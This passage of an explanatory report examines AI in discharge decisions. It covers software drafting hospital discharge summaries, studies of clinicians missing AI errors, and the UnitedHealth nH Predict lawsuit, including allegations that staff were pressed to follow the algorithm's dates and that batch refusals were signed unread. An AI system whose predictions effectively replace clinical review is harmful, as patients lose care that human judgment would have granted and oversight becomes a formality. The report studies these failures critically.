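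Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls without help and saved about £35 in staff costs per patient. The 20 participants interviewed were mostly content with it for routine follow-up but disliked the lack of a human element when something had gone wrong. Meinert and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and asked for a larger study at a more varied group of hospitals.

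## Discharge from hospital wards: software drafts, a clinician signs

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital sends out some of DERM's discharge letters without a dermatologist's review. The rule is stricter on its wards, where software drafts much of the letter that a patient takes home but a clinician has to check and sign it. Hospitals in several countries are trying similar software with the same safeguard. How well the signature protects patients depends on what clinicians notice when they read a draft.

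A wrong decision to discharge can send home a patient who still needs hospital care. A mistake in the discharge summary, the letter to the patient and her family doctor, may cause harm weeks later, for example when the doctor restarts a drug that the ward had stopped. Automation is much more advanced for the summary than for the decision.

### What the software does at Sentara

Ward software can estimate when a patient will be ready to leave, flag patients who may be ready now, draft the discharge summary and explain the discharge instructions through a nurse on a screen. Sentara, a non-profit with 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, announced in October 2026 that it was using AI to help monitor and discharge patients. The software, Regard, works with the electronic health record. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge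 timelines* (2026) reports that Regard helps physicians and case managers, who arrange care after discharge, work through a patient's admission chart and notes. More than 150 US hospitals use it.

Sentara began testing Regard at four hospitals in 2022. The software scans the record, suggests diagnoses and drafts notes that clinicians review, edit and sign, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sentara Health rolls out AI assistant at 12 hospitals*. MedCity News' *Sentara Health Scales Its Use of Regard's AI Following Strong ROI* (2025) reports that all 12 hospitals had it by July 2025 for reviewing charts and drafting discharge summaries. By these accounts, Regard supports decisions and a physician makes the final decision to send a patient home, so the newspaper's phrase "determine discharge timelines" probably overstates its role.

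Sentara's "virtual nursing" is also less automated than it sounds. More than 50 human nurses work remotely, answering patients' questions and preparing them for discharge (Southwick, 2026, *Sentara Health embraces virtual nursing and AI*). Sentara says that patients now understand their instructions better and usually leave sooner. If so, the improvement is mainly due to the extra nurses.

Part of Regard's appeal is financial. Sentara's pilot returned two to four times what it cost, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sentara Health Sees ROI From AI-Based Chart Review in Its Hospitals* (2025), which describes benefits for both billing codes and care. US hospitals generally earn more for treating sicker patients, so software that finds unlisted diagnoses can pay for itself. Another supplier, Ambience Healthcare, sells Discharge Readiness as part of a wider package. Pennic (2026), in *Ambience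 Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index*, reports that the package raised one customer's case mix index, a measure of how costly a hospital's patients are to treat, by 6.5%. The rise may reflect more accurate records, but it does not show whether patients went home at the right time.

A fair test of a discharge forecast would measure both length of stay and how many patients are readmitted, because a hospital can shorten stays by sending people home too early. Good recent evidence on both is hard to find, even though suppliers promote these tools widely.

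Even an accurate forecast can give the wrong discharge date, because a model trained on past stays predicts when the hospital usually sent similar patients home. Some of those patients may have waited two extra days for transport, and others may have left early because the ward needed the bed. Insurers use similar predictions to decide how long to pay for nursing care, where the date matters even more to the patient.

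### Software alone does not appear to discharge inpatients

No hospital appears to let software discharge an inpatient without a clinician's signature. This conclusion is based on a lack of reports rather than a survey of hospitals, so there could be exceptions.

Hospitals have less reason to remove the clinician from ward discharge than from a skin clinic. DERM can save a dermatologist an appointment, but doctors and nurses on a ward already see their patients every day, so dropping the final approval would save them little time. They also know things that may never reach the record, such as whether a patient can manage the stairs at home or seems more confused than yesterday.

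Software could still influence the decision without making it. If it predicts that a patient will be ready to leave tomorrow, a manager may book her transport and promise her bed to someone else. A doctor who wants to keep her then has to argue for a delay. It is not known whether this happens often, but a hospital that buys a forecasting tool should probably check for it.

### The NHS discharge letter

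Chelsea and Westminster hospital developed the AI-Assisted Discharge Summary tool and has used it since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally through a shared data platform, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that a second London trust now uses it too.

According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of a meeting that scrutinised the project, a language model drafts the account of the hospital stay from the clinical notes, and a clinician edits it. The clinician writes three parts without the model: the changes to the patient's medicines, a summary of what staff told the patient, and advice on when to seek help. Mistakes in these parts could harm a patient quickly, so it is sensible to keep the model out of them.

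The hospital's team told the meeting that the tool cut the time spent on summaries by 30–40%, that the summaries were better and that audits after discharge had found no safety problems. The team also hoped faster letters would let patients leave earlier, but had no evidence of this yet.

Doctors' organisations were less comfortable. The chair of the Royal College of GPs, which represents family doctors, told Digital Health News that she wanted an independent evaluation, including tests in high-pressure settings, before any wider use. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said it had been assured that a human would sign off every letter but was still worried about the speed of the rollout. At the later meeting, a BMA member questioned whether a general-purpose language model should do this work at all, and whether the tool still belonged in Class I, the lowest-risk class.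 The hospital replied that the software helped with administrative drafting and left clinical decisions to clinicians. The ICO's representative warned that without an approved tool, clinicians might use outside AI products that the NHS does not control.

The member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patients' information, asked whether clinicians would check less carefully as they got used to the tool. The project team accepted the risk and plans to audit samples of letters and add controls where short review times or unusual editing suggest that someone is signing without reading.

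### The London study of AI drafts

The most favourable evidence for AI summaries comes from another London group, Kathleen Goldsmith and colleagues, who published *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* in JAMA Network Open in 2026. They took 1,294 real stays at five hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. They kept the clinician's original summary for 649 of the stays and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write a new one from the record for the other 645. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries then judged them without knowing which ones the model had written.

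The doctors would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians' summaries, according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that in the clinical summary section, 26.2% of AI versions scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or wrong information, against 45.1% of the clinicians' versions. For plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

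These harm scores look high given the approval rates. If the doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries and gave 26.2% a harm score of 3 or more, they must have been willing to sign at least 18% of all the AI summaries, with minor changes at most, despite seeing some potential for harm. Perhaps the minor changes would have fixed the problem, or the harm was slight. But being willing to sign a summary is a looser standard than finding it free of dangerous mistakes. The same calculation for the clinicians' own summaries gives at least 15%.

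No patient went home with one of the AI summaries, although Yesil's headline calls this a trial. The doctors reviewed old cases, and half the patients had stayed three days or less, so the results may not apply to someone who has spent six weeks in intensive care. The clinicians had also written their summaries during ordinary shifts, while the researchers had designed the AI's instructions with clinicians beforehand. The comparison is fair if the aim is to improve on current practice, but it doesn't show how well a doctor could write with more time.

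Studies elsewhere have been less favourable. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians judged them blind. The AI summaries were more concise and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covered 100 stays in San Francisco. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that overall quality was similar and that the AI versions were again more concise but less comprehensive. Part of the AI's lead in London may therefore be because the summaries it was compared with were weak.

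### What emergency doctors missed

A trial at a children's emergency department, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, came closer to testing the value of the clinician's signature. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children being discharged to have their documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. A doctor checked every draft before signing it.

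Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports how the doctors dealt with two types of error:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two rates. An unsupported statement probably stands out because the doctor has just seen the child and doesn't remember any such thing. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes. "PE", for example, can mean physical examination, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or pulmonary embolism. A tired doctor may accept a plausible expansion, and would often have to check the original note to catch the mistake.

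Twenty errors of these types remained in 58 documents, or roughly one for every three patients. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be serious, but 58 documents are too few to rule out serious errors in one of every 20. The AI drafts did not measurably change how well families understood the instructions. The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

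Omissions may be harder still to catch, and neither row of the table covers them. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, explains that a reader has to recognise what is absent. It also cites evidence that human checking can cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out clinically relevant information and 42% contained invented information. GPT-4 is several generations old and current models probably do better, but doctors still have to check their drafts for omissions.

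### Why the two results point in different directions

The London study and the emergency trial measured different things, so their results are compatible. The London study measured the quality of drafts by having doctors judge summaries against the record and look for faults. Doctors in the emergency trial had to finish a document so that a child could go home, so that result shows how much a clinician's sign-off improves a draft.

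Both matter, since the number of errors that reach a family doctor depends on how many the draft contains and what share the signer misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors writing alone leave 40 errors in every 100 summaries, while AI drafts of the same summaries contain 30 and the signer catches half. Then 15 errors get through, far fewer than 40, even though the checking is mediocre. Without the signer, all 30 would get through, which is still fewer than 40 but twice as many as with the check. A weaker model that made 100 errors would leave 50 after the same check, more than doctors leave when writing alone.

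Signers may become less careful as drafts improve, but the calculation assumes they won't. A doctor who has read 200 good drafts in a row has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and the National Data Guardian's representative was worried about this.

Two experiments compared unedited software drafts, edited drafts and documents that doctors wrote alone. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 eye doctors in Kyoto to write summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six South Korean emergency physicians work on 50 cases, and JUCM reports the results.

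| | Doctor alone | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto summaries, overall quality out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto referral letters, overall quality out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| South Korean notes, completeness out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |

In Kyoto, the AI drafts scored lowest before doctors edited them and highest afterwards. The edited drafts' advantage over documents doctors wrote alone was statistically clear for the referral letters but not for the summaries. Only one specialist scored each case, and the hospital's eye department had helped to develop the software. In South Korea, the edited notes scored higher than the doctors' own on every reported measure. Editing made the AI drafts slightly less complete, presumably because the doctors removed details they thought unnecessary, and some of those cuts may have been sensible.

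The Kyoto results also cast doubt on how much time AI drafts save when doctors check them carefully. Doctors with AI drafts finished summaries about a minute faster on average but took 53 seconds longer over referral letters, and either difference could be due to chance. A hospital that expects to save a lot of time may be expecting its clinicians to check less carefully than those in the experiment.

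Over ten weeks, Stanford tested a system in live use that drafted discharge summaries for 11 hospital physicians using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The physicians could edit or ignore the drafts, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* explains, and they reported some omissions but few fabrications. The time savings were modest, but the physicians' burnout scores fell. The potential for harm looked low, although a test with 11 physicians on one unit is too small to show much about rare errors.

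### Checking the checkers after launch

A clinician's signature applies to one letter, but someone has to look across many letters to see that a model has started making a new type of mistake after an update. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a study may not mention a hospital's routine checks, and 12 is a small sample. Still, if formal oversight after launch were common, at least one of the studies would probably have described it.

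Chelsea and Westminster's audits after discharge are therefore valuable. Its plan to monitor editing behaviour is less convincing by itself. In the emergency trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left in 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations, so counting edits would have made them look attentive. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited draft with the signed letter to find the errors that persist. Someone also has to check both against the patient's notes, because the comparison alone won't reveal a mistake that appears in both. Hospitals could also avoid one source of error by setting the software to leave ambiguous abbreviations unchanged and prompt the doctor for their meaning.

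Nurses complain instead that they sometimes can't overrule the software at all. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override an AI system that has put her on a shift she asked not to work. The system schedules staff and has no part in discharge, so her story isn't evidence that nurses can't stop a patient from being sent home.

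Susan's hospital does use software for discharge, an AI nurse on a screen. It can't recognize an older man's accented speech, and he doesn't understand how to arrange his follow-up with specialists. He throws a shoe at the screen. The account is a composite, so it can't show how often this happens, but it points to a failure that a signed summary would not reveal. The summary could be entirely correct and the patient could still go home without knowing what to do next.

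Wells and Park also found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. At Chelsea and Westminster, the clinician who signs the letter is formally and fully responsible for what it says. If the emergency trial's results apply there, she will sometimes have to answer for mistakes that most of her colleagues would also have missed.

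## Ending paid nursing-home care: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital, much as tools on some hospital wards forecast a discharge date. It belongs to naviHealth, a Tennessee company. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in 2020.

In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They say nH Predict took over decisions that doctors should have made, and that patients' paid care ended too early as a result. UnitedHealth says the software only helps staff to plan and that physicians make every decision to refuse care. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, has not reached trial, and no court has decided which account is true.

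### How a notice ends a stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can have the government pay their bills directly or join Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their benefits. By 2023 about 30.8 million people, just over half of those eligible, had chosen a private plan, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so an insurer that covers fewer days in a nursing home keeps more of the money. UnitedHealth Group replies in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that Congress created these plans partly to control spending, and that Medicare's administrators expect insurers to check whether care is necessary.

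Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, but only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only there. Frailty alone doesn't qualify a patient. Someone with a broken hip may qualify in the first week but not in the fifth, so the insurer has a legitimate reason to keep checking.

When the insurer decides that a patient no longer qualifies, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before the payments stop. She must then pay for the bed herself if she wants to stay. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that some plaintiffs paid up to $70,000. For a patient who can't afford that, the notice is in effect a discharge. If she later wins an appeal, the insurer can refund what she spent but can't restore the weeks of therapy she missed.

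The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was hospitalized, that appeals were made on his behalf and that it refused to cover his later care, but denies that it did anything wrong.

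### How nH Predict produces an estimate

According to the complaint, which relies heavily on reporting by the health news site STAT, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million past patients. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit accuses insurance company of using faulty AI to deny Medicare patient* (2023) describes a sample report, filed by the plaintiffs, that uses scores for mobility, activity and cognition to produce an expected length of stay. UnitedHealth lists other outputs, including the likely intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, the help the patient will need afterwards and where similar patients went next.

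An estimate of this kind describes a group. In an invented example, the patients most like a certain woman stayed between 10 and 40 days, and half had left by day 18. Day 18 is a sensible date for planning her wheelchair and home visits, but it would be much too early to stop payment for many of these patients, because half the group stayed longer. Some of the past stays were probably also too short, because the patients' insurers had stopped paying.

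UnitedHealth says naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. By its account, a coordinator talks to the patient, her family and the nursing home, and uses the nH Predict estimate to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether she still needs to be there. At a review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or sends the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth says that only a medical director can refuse coverage, after individually reviewing the patient's records against Medicare's criteria, and that medical directors don't rely on nH Predict when they do this.

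If this account is accurate, the process has a sensible safeguard, because a member of staff can approve care alone but a physician must be involved in a refusal, which is more likely to hurt the patient. In the skin cancer pathway at Chelsea and Westminster, by contrast, DERM can discharge a patient alone, and doctors see only the patients it does not discharge.

The estimate could still affect who loses coverage. A patient with a 12-day estimate may face her first serious review well before one with a 30-day estimate, even if they recover at the same speed, and each review is another chance for the insurer to stop paying. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment, but only the company's records can show how far they depart from the software's dates in practice.

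The sample report is also inconclusive. It ends with a note that the health plan received it "for consideration in authorizing care and treatment", which sounds like more than planning. But coordinators can authorise care and can't refuse it, so the phrase is compatible with UnitedHealth's account.

### The 1% target

The complaint alleges that naviHealth set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed people who departed from the projections. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, says the target was for 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

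The target is easier to understand as an average over many patients, because 1% of a single 20-day stay is less than five hours. A coordinator with 50 patients, each projected to stay 20 days, would have 1,000 projected days and could exceed them by ten. If she let one woman with an infected wound stay ten days longer, she would use up the whole allowance and could extend anyone else's stay only if another patient left early.

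A coordinator in that position could make an exception for any one patient, but not for many. She would have the information and the formal authority to disagree with the software, but her employer would penalise her for using that authority. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had much the same problem. A target for coordinators wouldn't prove that the medical directors also followed the software, though it would affect which cases reached them.

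### What the two sides dispute

The plaintiffs' central claim is that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. They allege that the company stopped paying on the date the software gave, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and that patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before UnitedHealth began refusing payment. They also say that when patients and doctors asked for the nH Predict report, staff refused to provide it because it was proprietary. If so, patients had to challenge decisions without seeing a document that may have influenced them.

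UnitedHealth denies all of this. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The company's position has become more specific, at least as the court has recorded it. In early 2025 the judge, citing a footnote in one of UnitedHealth's briefs, noted that the company denied "any use" of nH Predict, though the footnote may have made a narrower point. By February 2026 the company was explaining how coordinators use the software for patients already in nursing homes. It added that coordinators had not used it for any part of prior authorisation, the approval of care before it starts, since May 2023, which implies that they had used it there earlier.

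Both accounts could be partly right. A physician may have signed every refusal after reading the file, while the estimate determined which files she saw and when. In that case, the software would have changed how long people stayed without making a decision in the sense the lawsuit requires.

### Why the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law, including bad faith by an insurer and unfair business practices. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He considered two obstacles to the claims, and the plaintiffs overcame the first entirely.

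People who dispute a Medicare decision must normally finish the official appeals before they can sue. A patient first appeals to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer, and can then ask it to reconsider. The next stages are an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed every stage, but Tunheim excused them because of two allegations, which he had to treat as true at this point in the case. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals, which kept those claims out of court. Tunheim also accepted that the delay could cause harm that later payment would not repair. UnitedHealth denies handling appeals this way.

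The second obstacle was the Medicare Act, under which federal standards displace state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for state rules on licensing and solvency. A Minnesota court therefore can't use state law to decide whether UnitedHealth's way of reviewing claims was reasonable, and this ended most of the case.

The breach of contract claims survived because they depended on UnitedHealth's own words. The company told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions on their care, and did not mention artificial intelligence. To decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, the court has to compare the documents with what the staff did, without applying a state standard for Medicare plans. For the same reason, the court let stand a claim that UnitedHealth breached the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which forbids one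 party to a contract from depriving the other of what they agreed. Tunheim called these matters of "basic contract principles".

This is an odd basis for such an important case. The court will decide whether the people named in a booklet were the ones who stopped paying for Mr Lokken's rehabilitation, not whether he needed more than 19 days of it. Another insurer could probably avoid the same claim by adding a sentence about software to its booklet, without treating any patient differently.

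The promise is also vaguer than it looks. Care coordinators are clinicians, so UnitedHealth can argue that they count as clinical services staff. If a nurse looked at the software's date and accepted it, a jury might have to consider whether she made the decision or only passed it on.

### The March 2026 discovery order

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two stages, starting with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. When the two sides continued to disagree, she went through the plaintiffs' requests one at a time in the 9 March *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

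| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home claims | Policies, procedures and training since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where it does not use nH Predict |
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, who developed it, and whether they meant it to supplant physicians | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
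| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with post-acute claims, and any projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute decisions | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
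| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | None of what the plaintiffs requested |
| Notices ending coverage | The staff who decided on notices for 300 patients | The staff for everyone else, who number in the thousands |

UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so documents from the two years before let the plaintiffs compare how staff worked with and without it. The records on incentives may matter most, since they should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

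Elkins wrote only that she was not persuaded that the source code was relevant to the contract claims. Her reason was probably that the code would show how nH Predict turns a patient's scores into a number of days, while the dispute is about how people used that number. An email telling coordinators never to exceed it would be far better evidence of a broken promise than the formula would.

The order leaves out the code and the data, and without the data the plaintiffs can't test their claim that the software is inaccurate. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff takes the order as a sign that courts may require insurers to disclose the inner workings of such tools. The order does cover the company's procedures and aims, but it protects the code and data, which most people would call nH Predict's inner workings. The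 plaintiffs could win the case without anyone outside the company learning how accurate the estimates were.

### The case since March

UnitedHealth had 21 days to produce the documents and missed the deadline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company's lawyers blamed the volume of data and the age of the records, some nearly nine years old, and that Elkins gave the company until 29 April. She later granted another short extension in an *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

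The argument then turned to damages, which the plaintiffs seek for what they call a "price premium". They say that members paid for a plan in which clinicians would decide on their care, received something worth less, and so overpaid. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) mentions compensation for the broken promises themselves as an alternative. The premium theory is attractive to the plaintiffs because a jury could calculate an overpayment without working out how long each patient should have stayed.

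In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) for permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts won't award damages that would in effect rewrite a price a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known about their theory for two years. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, which only lets UnitedHealth argue it.

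No judge has yet agreed that the plaintiffs can represent other patients in a class action. In May the court gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask, and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). Those dates may have moved, because Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

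The plaintiffs were old and ill when they sued. Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull have died since the amended complaint of April 2024, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs. If UnitedHealth has to pay, much of the money will go to heirs.

### The 90% error rate

The complaint's most quoted allegation is that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal get more than 90% of refusals reversed, and they count those reversals as the software's mistakes. Nobody calculated the rate by comparing the software's estimates with what patients needed. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole market.

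The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, which mostly cover people of working age and are not part of Medicare. Potter reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 refusals.

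| | Complaint's figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed on appeal | 180 | 9,600 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong refusals | 99.98% | 97.6% |

By the complaint's numbers, 180 refusals are known to be wrong and nothing is known about 99,800 others, so the true error rate could be almost anything. Even counting the 180 as errors assumes that a reversal always means the insurer was mistaken, but some appeals may succeed because the patient's doctor sends in records that were missing the first time.

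The patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Families with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make the 90% figure too high for patients who don't. But a confused patient with no relatives nearby may also have a strong case and never appeal. The first effect is probably stronger, though the appeal figures alone can't confirm this.

A better method is to have independent clinicians check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a week of Medicare Advantage refusals from June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorisation had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many insurers and all kinds of care, and it came from just before UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict, so the 13% isn't an error rate for the software. But it shows how far the share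 of appealed refusals that are overturned can be from the share of all refusals that are wrong. Even at 13%, over 400,000 of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have been mistakes.

Even a perfect count of wrong refusals would leave nH Predict's accuracy uncertain. If UnitedHealth stops paying on the predicted day and the patient leaves because she can't afford to stay, the prediction looks correct because UnitedHealth acted on it. Hospitals that stop checking DERM's discharges have a similar problem.

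### The Senate's figures

On 17 October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care. Elkins cites its finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The Senate staff reported that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for prior authorisation of post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022.

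This is better evidence than the 90% figure because it covers all requests, including those of patients who never appealed. But it doesn't show that the software caused the rise. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff, training and procedures along with nH Predict, and any of them could have made the company stricter. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline, since many insurers relaxed their rules on prior authorisation early in the pandemic. And the figures cover requests to start care, whereas Mr Lokken lost coverage for care he was already receiving. Elkins used the report only to decide which documents were relevant. Those documents may show whether refusals rose first among patients whose cases went through nH Predict. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence against the software.

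### Cigna's PxDx

Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, and that patients are suing Cigna over a different system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). PxDx checks the test or treatment on a bill against a list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to Potter's summary of the complaint, Cigna's doctors then refused the mismatched claims in batches, at about one a second.

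At that speed a doctor would get through 3,600 claims in an hour. No one can read a medical record in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors signed off on the software's findings without checking them. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it can't stop anyone from receiving care because it is used after treatment.

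That last point distinguishes PxDx from nH Predict, because a patient whose claim fails in PxDx has already had her test and gets an unexpected bill, while a patient in a nursing home may lose her care. The Cigna allegations are also more clear-cut about the role of physicians. Cigna's doctors allegedly took too little time to have studied anything, while UnitedHealth's medical directors may have studied each case carefully, and the plaintiffs have to prove that they didn't. The two systems also use different information, since PxDx checks a bill against a fixed list and nH Predict at least starts from the patient's age and condition.

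The Cigna case is at about the same stage. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to seek approval for a class action and scheduled written arguments on that request into February 2027.

### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Medicare already requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Since 2024, the reviewer has also needed expertise in the relevant field. The insurer must also consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

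The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, applied these rules to software in guidance issued in February 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but it can't end her coverage based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess her condition and find that she no longer needs that level of care. This process is very close to what UnitedHealth says its medical directors do, and the guidance prohibits what the plaintiffs allege. However, the agency is responsible for enforcing the rules, and after Tunheim's decision patients will find it hard to enforce them through state law.

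California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's individual circumstances. The law also forbids insurers' tools from basing a determination solely on a group dataset, which would cover a refusal based entirely on how long similar patients had stayed. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make refusals, even in part.

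These laws probably don't protect people in Medicare Advantage, because federal standards override most state law on those plans. A Wisconsin version of SB 1120 therefore probably wouldn't have helped Lokken's family. The state laws mainly protect people with private insurance that the states regulate.

A law that requires a physician to decide may still fail to secure a real review, because a doctor who signs a batch of refusals in a few seconds has formally decided each one. Arizona tried to address this with a law that took effect in July 2026, which requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know how long the director spent on each file and how often she disagreed with the software, and insurers don't normally publish either figure.

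## Approving customers to trade options: Robinhood's approval bots

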